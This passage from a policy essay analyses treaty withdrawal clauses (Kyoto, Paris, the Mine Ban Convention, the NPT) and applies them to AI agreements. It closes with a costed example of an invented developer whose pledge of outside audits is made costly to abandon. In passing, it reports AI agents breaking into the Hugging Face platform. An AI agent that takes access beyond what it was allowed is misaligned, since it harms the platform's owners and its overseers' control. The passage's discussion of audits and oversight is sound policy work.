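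The INF clause also burdened only a state that left openly. If the American accusation was right, Russia violated the treaty for years while remaining a party to it, and the withdrawal clause never required it to explain itself.

Domestic law can make leaving harder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, the president could give notice under that treaty without consulting Congress. But in December 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding the president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. Nobody has tested the law in court. Its approval requirement is much like a charter that requires trustees to approve a change.

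### Kyoto and Paris

Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol is an unusually clear example of a state leaving a treaty before it had to pay to comply. Under the protocol, Canada had promised that its greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012 would average 6% below their 1990 level. By 2011 they were well above that level. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the target would cost about C$14 billion, mostly for emission credits from other countries.

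The Kyoto Protocol required a year's notice. Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011 and ceased to be a member on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the target period ended. If it had given notice a month later, it would still have been a member when the period ended.

The clause made Canada's decision public, and the press covered it around the world. But the notice period did not hinder Canada, since the government could give notice early enough to leave before the deadline. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) notes that a state remains responsible after exit for violations that occurred before it left. That rule was little use here, because nobody could say Canada had missed a five-year target until the five years were over.

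A better clause would have kept Canada bound by any target period that had already begun. The sample notice clause for AI developers similarly keeps them bound for models already in training.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has a similar one-year notice period, but a member must wait three years before it can give notice (UNFCCC, *On the Possibility to Withdraw from the Paris Agreement*, 2017). Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. The country gave notice on 4 November 2019, the first day it could, and left on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. Joe Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside the agreement.

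Because of the clause, the United States was out of the Paris Agreement for only three and a half months after deciding in 2017 to leave. The delay was mostly formal, since Trump had said in 2017 that the country would immediately stop carrying out its climate pledge, which was not legally binding anyway. The United States could also have left sooner, in 2018, by withdrawing from the older climate convention on which the agreement rests. A state that leaves the convention also leaves the agreement, and the United States had been in the convention long enough to withdraw with one year's notice.

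The second exit was much quicker. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the official notice of withdrawal, records that it was submitted on 27 January 2025 and would take effect exactly a year later. The three-year waiting period runs from the date the agreement took effect for each member, and for the United States it had ended in February 2024. A waiting period mainly protects a young agreement, because once it has passed, every later government can leave on the ordinary notice.

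No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement, whereas banks left their climate alliance one after another. The agreement's exit terms probably explain little of this, because a government that can miss targets and deadlines while remaining a member has little reason to leave. Each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. New targets were due in February 2025, and Finke reports that only 57 of 194 members had submitted theirs by September.

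### The Mine Ban Convention and the wartime bar

According to the encyclopedia article *Ottawa Treaty*, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to withdraw from the Mine Ban Convention in 2025. All five are near Russia and had decided that they might need landmines again. The withdrawals took effect in December 2025 for the three Baltic states, in January 2026 for Finland and in February 2026 for Poland.

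The clause made these withdrawals fully visible. Each government had to explain itself to all the other members and the Security Council, and each gave much the same reason, that Russia had invaded Ukraine and might attack them next. The clause also delayed the withdrawals by six months, but it didn't deter any of the five governments, and one of its terms may have led them to leave sooner. A country that waited until Russia attacked would still have been fighting when its notice period ended, and the bar on leaving during a war would have kept it in the convention until the war was over. Any government that thought it might want mines in a war therefore had to leave in peacetime.

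Ukraine had not left the convention before the war and couldn't complete a withdrawal while the war lasted, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention instead. Other members objected that the convention has no provision for suspension. The bar on wartime withdrawal kept Ukraine formally bound, which may matter after the war, but it was unlikely to make Ukrainian commanders give up a weapon they thought they needed.

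An AI agreement might include a similar bar, such as forbidding members to leave during a crisis in which several of them are racing to build the same system. But nervous members would probably leave at the first sign of such a crisis. Letting a member suspend one duty for a fixed time, with a penalty, might keep more of them in, for the same reason that an escape clause with a penalty can keep a company from abandoning its policy.

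### Exit windows and duties that survive

*Content of final provisions*, a guide from the International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO), describes two ways a state can leave a labour convention. It can formally denounce the convention, or its membership can end automatically when it ratifies a newer convention that revises the old one. Only denunciation has to wait for an exit window, so a state can leave at other times by ratifying the newer convention.

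One of these conventions, from 1948, banned night work for women in industry. In July 1991 the European Community's highest court ruled that such a ban conflicted with equal treatment. Several governments, including those of France, Belgium, Italy and Spain, left the convention in the final weeks before the withdrawal window closed in late February 1992. Otherwise they would have had to wait until 2001.

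A treaty that allows withdrawal only during one year in every ten makes withdrawals predictable and keeps a passing political mood from ending a commitment in the other nine. But if the window opens for all members at once, those with doubts must decide at the same time, when each can see the others leaving. Starting each member's ten-year cycle on the date it joined would avoid this. Ten years is far too long for frontier AI, but a developer could promise to consider weakening its policy only once a year, on a date that critics could prepare for.

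The International Criminal Court's founding treaty imposes some of the strongest duties that survive withdrawal. A state can leave on a year's notice, but it remains responsible for obligations that arose while it was a member. The Philippines left in March 2019, after the court began examining the killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. In March 2025, under a new president who had fallen out with Duterte's family, the Philippine police arrested Duterte on the court's warrant and sent him to The Hague. The charges covered the years when the country was a member. Withdrawal had not protected him, although he might well be free if his allies had stayed in power.

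The notice period for leaving the International Criminal Court gave two countries time to reverse their withdrawals. South Africa and The Gambia both gave notice in 2016 and revoked it within months, South Africa after one of its courts ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and The Gambia after its president lost an election. Neither reversal required anyone to punish the country for leaving, only a delay long enough for a court or voters to object.

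### What leaving costs a state

States rarely leave treaties. Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from more than 5,400 multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* used a narrower definition, counting only cases in which one state left while others stayed bound. It found 572 exits from 1945 to 2010, against 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications.

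Schmidt then measured what happened to states that left a treaty, using only the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave, because one exit makes others more likely. The study tracked how often other countries ratified agreements with the departing state before and after its exit, and compared the treaty's members with countries that had never joined. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opens between them after the exit is an effect of the exit.

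After a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years than they otherwise would have. Countries outside the treaty did not react this way. The effect was larger when the exit attracted more attention. Leaving a security or economic treaty also reduced agreements on unrelated subjects, while leaving a human rights or environmental treaty reduced them only in the same field.

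This is evidence that countries lose something by leaving treaties, and no one has shown as much for companies that drop climate targets. But 8% fewer agreements over seven years is a small loss to a government that believes its survival is at stake. The figure is also an average, not an estimate of what a country as powerful as the United States or China would lose. Ratification is only one kind of cooperation, too. A partner might keep signing agreements while sharing less intelligence, or make a show of refusing to sign while cooperating as before.

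Every country could see the withdrawals, but only those with a stake in the abandoned agreement responded. An AI company can give others a similar stake by making its commitment jointly with named partners, such as hospitals, insurers or other developers. Those partners then have their own reason to treat the company differently if it withdraws.

The political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau treat a treaty's exit terms as part of the bargain between governments. An easy exit makes a government more willing to join, while a hard one makes the other members' promises worth more. Terms vary a lot, which suggests that negotiators choose them deliberately instead of copying a standard clause. According to Finke, a four-month notice period would be shorter than most of those in the 86 agreements Koremenos and Nau analysed.

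### Why rare exits don't prove deterrence

A withdrawal clause can look successful because few members leave, even if it has not changed what any member does. In a treaty with a hundred members, ninety-five might have no wish to do what it bans, four might do it secretly, and one might leave. The exit rate would then be only 1%.

Many states join a treaty because it requires little that they weren't already doing. The states most likely to want to withdraw often never sign, as with India, Pakistan and Israel and the NPT. Others stay and cheat. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme in breach of the convention that banned it. No member has ever withdrawn from that convention, so judged by membership alone it would rank among the most successful arms treaties in history, despite the breach.

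Comparing treaties with strict and lenient exit terms doesn't establish whether strict terms keep members from leaving. If negotiators write strict terms where they most fear that members will leave, those treaties may lose more members than others even if the terms discourage withdrawal. The best evidence comes from governments that started to leave and turned back, such as North Korea in 1993 and South Africa in 2017, but there are few such cases and each reversal had other causes.

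Likewise, if none of the White House accord's six signatories formally withdraws, that will be very weak evidence that the accord restrains them.

### Making leavers return nuclear supplies

The NPT offers its members help with peaceful nuclear technology. A state can therefore join, buy reactors and fuel under inspection, learn how to use them, and leave with everything it needs for a weapon. The state's main inspection agreement with the IAEA ends when it leaves the treaty.

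Before the 2005 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), France proposed that a state leaving the treaty should have to return nuclear equipment and material it had obtained from abroad, or freeze or dismantle them under international supervision. The Security Council adopted a version of this idea in Resolution 1887 in September 2009. It encouraged supplier countries to write into their export contracts a right to take back what they had supplied if the buyer ended its inspection agreement. It also encouraged them to require that inspections of those items continue even if the treaty no longer bound the buyer. American law already requires most of the country's nuclear cooperation agreements to include a right to demand the return of supplied items.

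Putting withdrawal conditions in nuclear supply contracts is easier than adding them to the NPT, because a supplier can include them in its next contract without other members' agreement. Amending the treaty takes a majority of all its members, including every recognised nuclear power. Its review conferences work by consensus, and many states without nuclear weapons object to new conditions on a right they were promised in 1968.

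Nuclear supplies that a state must return if it withdraws from a treaty have a weakness as collateral, because no outside party holds them. A reactor sits in the withdrawing state's territory, and after a few years of operation it is too radioactive to ship home. A government prepared to defy the Security Council can also refuse to return a supplier's equipment. North Korea would have lost little under such a rule, because it had built its main plutonium reactor itself.

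The threat should work better on countries that depend on foreign fuel and spare parts, since suppliers can cut those off. The closest equivalent in AI is dependence on rented computing power. A cloud provider can end a rental agreement the same day, while chips that a company has already bought are hard to recover. A commitment that a developer makes as a condition of renting computing power would therefore be easier to enforce than one made as a condition of buying chips.

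### Exit terms in proposals for AI agreements

The most detailed withdrawal terms for an AI treaty are in a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would cap the computing power used to train AI, require inspections of large groups of AI chips, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

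Article XV opens with terms taken from the arms treaties. The agreement has no end date, and a state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the agreement's technical body twelve months' notice. During those months, it must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the agreement's council approves, or permanently disable them.

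A state that has withdrawn would still be subject to the "Protective Actions" in Article XII if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres as a last resort. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the requirements during the notice period go beyond anything they readily found in past treaties.

In effect, a state that leaves the agreement is still bound by the draft's prohibition. This deals with a problem the NPT never solved, that a member can collect the benefits and then withdraw. Other articles support this by letting the council limit yearly chip production, so that no member builds up a stockpile before leaving. The draft also treats sales of chipmaking equipment more cautiously than sales of chips, because a factory would keep producing chips for years after a withdrawal.

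A clause requiring a state to dismantle its data centres in its last year as a member would be hard to enforce. A government that wants to leave in order to build superintelligence will refuse, and the other members will then have to decide whether to attack it. If that government is the United States or China, they may well decide not to. The clause would still matter because it would remove any doubt about what the refusal means, and inspectors would report within weeks that the chips had not moved.

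The draft cites North Korea as a warning that sanctions may not be enough, and suggests stronger options. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's chip clusters that could shut them down permanently. All new chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working, a shared version of the time-locked chips described earlier. Or members could put important data centres in third countries that would confiscate them if the owner left the treaty. Each option sets up the penalty before a country withdraws, so that it depends less on other members' willingness to act afterwards.

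The draft is weaker than the NPT in two smaller ways. Article XV doesn't require a withdrawing member to describe the extraordinary events behind its decision, and the notice goes only to the technical body. Requiring a full statement to every member and the Security Council would easily fix both. The draft should also say whether a member can suspend its duties, since several governments have used suspension to avoid a notice period.

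Finke recommends a much shorter notice period of four months for an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax the limits. If members couldn't then agree, they could extend it by two years or let it end.

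The proposed four-month notice period protects a government that leaves from an outsider, while the twelve-month period protects the remaining members from the government that leaves. But under a long notice period, a government that sees a rival about to overtake it may break the agreement instead of waiting a year to leave lawfully, and the others would then get no notice at all. One solution would be to allow a short notice period when inspectors confirm that an outsider is building, and require a long one in every other case.

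Finke assumes that reputation would be the main reason to comply. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why that may not hold for advanced AI. It considers a unilateral US promise not to use a decisive lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival. There is no treaty to leave, so withdrawal would only mean that the US government had changed its mind.

Other countries have two reasons to doubt such a promise. First, a state that acquired overwhelming power would depend much less on the goodwill of others, so the reputational loss that restrains it today could become negligible. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Second, a later president, or the same one after experiencing that power, might want different things. In the earlier formula, G could grow enormously while L shrank towards zero, and Schmidt's 7.9% would be no guide to such a case.

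The most relevant proposed remedy is escrow. The United States could place a large number of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and keep using them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This arrangement avoids the question of when to return the asset, which is a problem with escrowed money because a state could wait for repayment and attack the next day.

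Patell and Guest acknowledge that a sum that seems huge now might be trivial to a country made rich by AI. The amount in escrow might therefore have to grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. They also acknowledge that a state strong enough to break the promise might be strong enough to take its chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and its adversary at the same time. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

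Britain's proposal is at a much earlier stage. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

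The announcement contains no withdrawal terms, such as a notice period or a duty to give reasons, and does not specify whether the compact would be a treaty or a political declaration. These omissions are normal for a proposal with no agreed text but would be serious in the final version. G20 declarations are generally not legally binding, and a government can abandon one by ceasing to mention it.

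Even a non-binding compact could include a withdrawal clause. Each government could agree to give the others six months' notice before it stops applying any part of the compact, to publish its reasons, and to let independent checks already under way finish and report. Governments that intend to stay would give up very little by agreeing, and the clause is easiest to propose at the beginning, when none of them wants to be seen planning to leave.

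## Worked example of an audit pledge that is costly to leave

The pledge on outside audits is probably the easiest promise in the September 2026 White House accord to back with a penalty for withdrawal. Each signatory agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The auditor is to judge whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

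A company can do that much by signing a contract. The pledge's wording doesn't specify how much the auditor sees, how long it stays, whether it publishes anything, or whether the company can release a model before the auditor finishes.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI have read the pledge

Two signatories have published quite different plans to carry out the audit pledge. In October Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's employee-like access. It also named SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, as evaluators. It was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

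In November OpenAI said its agreements with four assessors fulfilled the accord. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

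Both arrangements plausibly satisfy the accord, so Anthropic could cut METR's access to what OpenAI's assessors get, or less, without breaking it.

### The pledge as a checkable duty

Suppose the imaginary developer from earlier sections, here called Larkfield, wants to do better. Larkfield, its figures and its clauses are all invented. On 1 January 2027 it publishes this text:

1. Until 31 December 2028, Larkfield will give no customer access to a new model before the auditor publishes its findings and a signed statement that it has finished every check in Annex A.
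2. Annex A, as dated 1 January 2027, covers Larkfield's controls during training, internal use and release. It defines a new model and lists the records and staff the auditor can consult.
3. If the auditor hasn't finished 60 days after receiving everything in Annex A, Larkfield may release the model together with the unfinished findings.
4. A change that weakens any of these duties takes effect 90 days after Larkfield publishes it with reasons. It does not apply to a model already in training.
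5. The board committee that receives the audit reports must approve any such change.

Annex A covers training and internal use because an audit of the finished model comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The annex could also specify how deep the audit goes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor.

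The first clause requires a finished audit, not a favourable one, because there is no agreed standard for calling a model safe. Larkfield could release a model that its auditor had sharply criticised, but customers would have the criticism first. The clause also delays only the release, so it gives the auditor no power to stop Larkfield from using a dangerous model internally.

### Adding the mechanisms one at a time

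As before, Larkfield would gain $500 million by dropping the promise, here by releasing its next model two months early. This example assumes that bad publicity would cost it $200 million, not the $1 billion used earlier, because customers and investors have reacted weakly to missed climate targets. If only the new text is available, outsiders have a 0.3 chance of noticing a silent rewrite, and only if one of them kept the old version. The expected loss from leaving is therefore $60 million. An honest company pays almost nothing extra but gives up some freedom to correct mistakes quickly.

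Larkfield then files the text and annex with an outside registry, which copies both pages every day. The registry's readers would now notice a rewrite, so the least noticeable way to leave the pledge is to keep the text unchanged and withhold data from the auditor. Outsiders have a 0.4 chance of noticing that, which raises the expected loss only to $80 million. Answering the registry's questions costs an honest company about $1 million a year.

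Next, Larkfield's contract with the auditor lets the auditor publish any refusal of access and any redaction it considers unjustified. If Larkfield dismisses the auditor or narrows its access, the auditor can announce this, and Larkfield must publish both sides' accounts within four business days. The contract runs until 30 June 2029, six months past the end of the duty. The auditor also records how its working conditions compare with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that Transluce will use in its report on OpenAI. Because the auditor can speak freely, outsiders have a 0.9 chance of learning that Larkfield has withheld data the auditor needs. Larkfield's expected loss is still only $180 million, and would be only $200 million if detection were certain. The auditor's staff, workspace and computing cost $20 million a year.

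So Larkfield deposits a $500 million bond with a trust company. It forfeits the money if a customer gets a new model before the auditor signs, or if a weaker duty takes effect before the end of 2028. An independent adjudicator, who sees the auditor's unredacted findings, has 30 days to certify that Larkfield kept its promise. Without that certification, the trust company pays out the bond. If the adjudicator has the error rates of the middling one described earlier, missing 30% of withdrawals and wrongly forfeiting 2% of honest companies' bonds a year, the bond adds $340 million to the cost of leaving. That brings the total to $520 million, slightly more than Larkfield would gain by leaving. The bond costs an honest company $50 million a year, mostly because the money is tied up.

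The fifth clause has a weakness because directors on the board committee may want the early release as much as management does. Larkfield therefore amends its charter to give the decision to trustees who own no shares. At a real company, an existing body might fill this role. For example, Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI's safety committee can already require the company to reduce risks. The trustees would learn of any attempt to weaken the duty lawfully, since it needs their consent. But their vote adds nothing to the expected loss from a quiet breach, because a company that is withholding what its auditor needs doesn't ask permission. Fees and a legal fund for the trustees cost $2 million a year.

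Finally, Larkfield writes the 1 January text of its pledge into its contracts with hospitals and other large customers. Each new model must arrive with the auditor's signed statement, so a customer would notice if it were missing. Customers who receive an unaudited model can reclaim fees through arbitration, up to $250 million in total. Arbitrators would award them $205 million on average after a quiet breach, and would mistakenly award $5 million a year against an honest company. The difference adds $200 million to the cost of leaving. Including legal fees, this arrangement costs an honest company $7 million a year.

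| Design so far | Expected loss from the quietest exit | Yearly cost to an honest company |
|---|---|---|
| New text | $60m | Almost nothing |
| With registry | $80m | $1m |
| With auditor free to speak | $180m | $21m |
| With bond | $520m | $71m |
| With trustees' vote | $520m | $73m |
| With customer contracts | $720m | $80m |

### Three tests

Each test starts from the complete design. Larkfield's next model is ready on Monday 1 March 2027, and the auditor expects to finish on 30 April.

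In the first test, Larkfield announces on 1 March that it is leaving the pledge and releases the model to customers the same day. In the second, it quietly deletes internal use from Annex A on 1 February, describes the edit as clearer formatting, and releases the model on 1 March without the auditor's signature.

| Mechanism | Announced exit | Silent rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | 1 March: records the announcement and marks the duty as still in force | 2 February: shows the deletion; by 8 February, labels it weaker |
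| Auditor | 1 March: confirms that it hasn't signed | 8 February: asks for internal records and gets a refusal; by 12 February, publishes the refusal |
| Trustees | From 1 March: can refuse consent; even with it, the change can't take effect before 30 May | The edit has no force without their consent |
| Bond | 1 April: trust company pays out, unless the adjudicator has certified compliance | 1 April: the same |
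| Customer contracts | From 1 March: customers can claim; refunds perhaps in late 2028 | From 1 March: the same |

The design passes the first test because an announced exit is hard for an adjudicator or arbitrator to miss, so Larkfield would lose about $935 million to gain $500 million. Refunds come last because arbitration is slow, as the unions found under the Bangladesh Accord. The bigger limitation is that customers already have the model before anyone collects money from Larkfield.

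Larkfield's silent rewrite also fails if the auditor insists on the old annex. Larkfield would do better to leave the annex unchanged and persuade the auditor that one week of records is enough to cover internal use. If the auditor agrees and signs, the registry has no edit to show, and the adjudicator and customers see a signed statement. An auditor that hopes Larkfield will hire it again has a reason to agree.

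The design fails the third test, in which Larkfield leaves after its rivals do. As in the earlier example, each rival that drops its own audit promise adds $150 million to what Larkfield would gain by leaving. Suppose each departure also cuts the cost of bad publicity by $50 million. When one rival leaves on 1 February, Larkfield's gain rises to $650 million and its expected loss falls to $675 million, so it stays by a margin of $25 million. When a second leaves on 22 February, the gain rises to $800 million and the expected loss falls to $630 million, so Larkfield leaves too.

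On 1 March, Larkfield would still lose by announcing its exit, which would cost it about $835 million. But it would gain on average by secretly withholding what the auditor needs and releasing the model early, even though the auditor would probably expose it within days and the trust company would probably pay out on 1 April. After a third departure, Larkfield would gain even by announcing its exit.

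A bond of about $750 million would be enough to keep Larkfield in the pledge after two other companies left, but it would cost an honest company $75 million a year instead of $50 million. An escape clause might be cheaper. If two rivals had verifiably released unaudited models, Larkfield could pay a fixed fee to release one model early and would remain bound for the next. Neither remedy would keep Larkfield in the pledge if the government threatened it on the scale that the Pentagon threatened Anthropic.

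### What a company can do alone

Larkfield could set up nearly all of this in January 2027 without waiting for its rivals or Congress. It needs willing outsiders to keep the registry, hold the bond and serve as trustees, and shareholders have to approve the charter amendment. It can write the other terms into contracts it was going to sign anyway. A company that finds $80 million a year too much could start with the text, the registry and the auditor's right to speak, which cost $21 million. On these figures, the smaller package wouldn't keep the company from leaving, but the public would probably find out if it did.

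Larkfield can't pass the third test alone. If its rivals had also posted bonds, the first departure would be less likely. Each company can make its promise separately to limit the antitrust risk, but use the same annex so that customers can compare audits. Several companies could also pay into a common fund that assigns auditors, like the one in the Gujarat study. An auditor would then have much less to gain by pleasing Larkfield.

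### What a standards body would add

An industry standards body could run that fund. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body in September that would test advanced models before release. The talks began before that month's alarm over AI safety and grew out of a July essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. He proposed a US-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokers.

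The companies' existing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" and leaves their timing and depth to the developer. A new body would add most if it made those decisions itself. It could also write a standard Annex A and choose each company's auditor and bond adjudicator. Elon Musk suggested having leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the expertise to do this, but they also benefit when a competitor's model is delayed.

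Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that without other tools, outside testers can't change what companies do. The tools she listed include measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a requirement to fix what the tests find. Larkfield's design has a way to tell outsiders about failed checks but doesn't require fixes, so Larkfield can publish a damning audit and release the model the next day.

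A voluntary body could make fixing the problems a condition of membership, but a company that disliked the condition could resign. FINRA doesn't have this difficulty because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. An AI body would need similar legislation to stop an unwilling developer from leaving.

A bill in Congress would make part of the audit pledge compulsory. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced, would set up federal oversight of frontier AI and require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI supports the bill. If the bill passed, a company that left the accord would still have to undergo the audit.

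The accord's signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Until Congress acts, a company that wants its audit pledge to be binding has to arrange the penalties itself.
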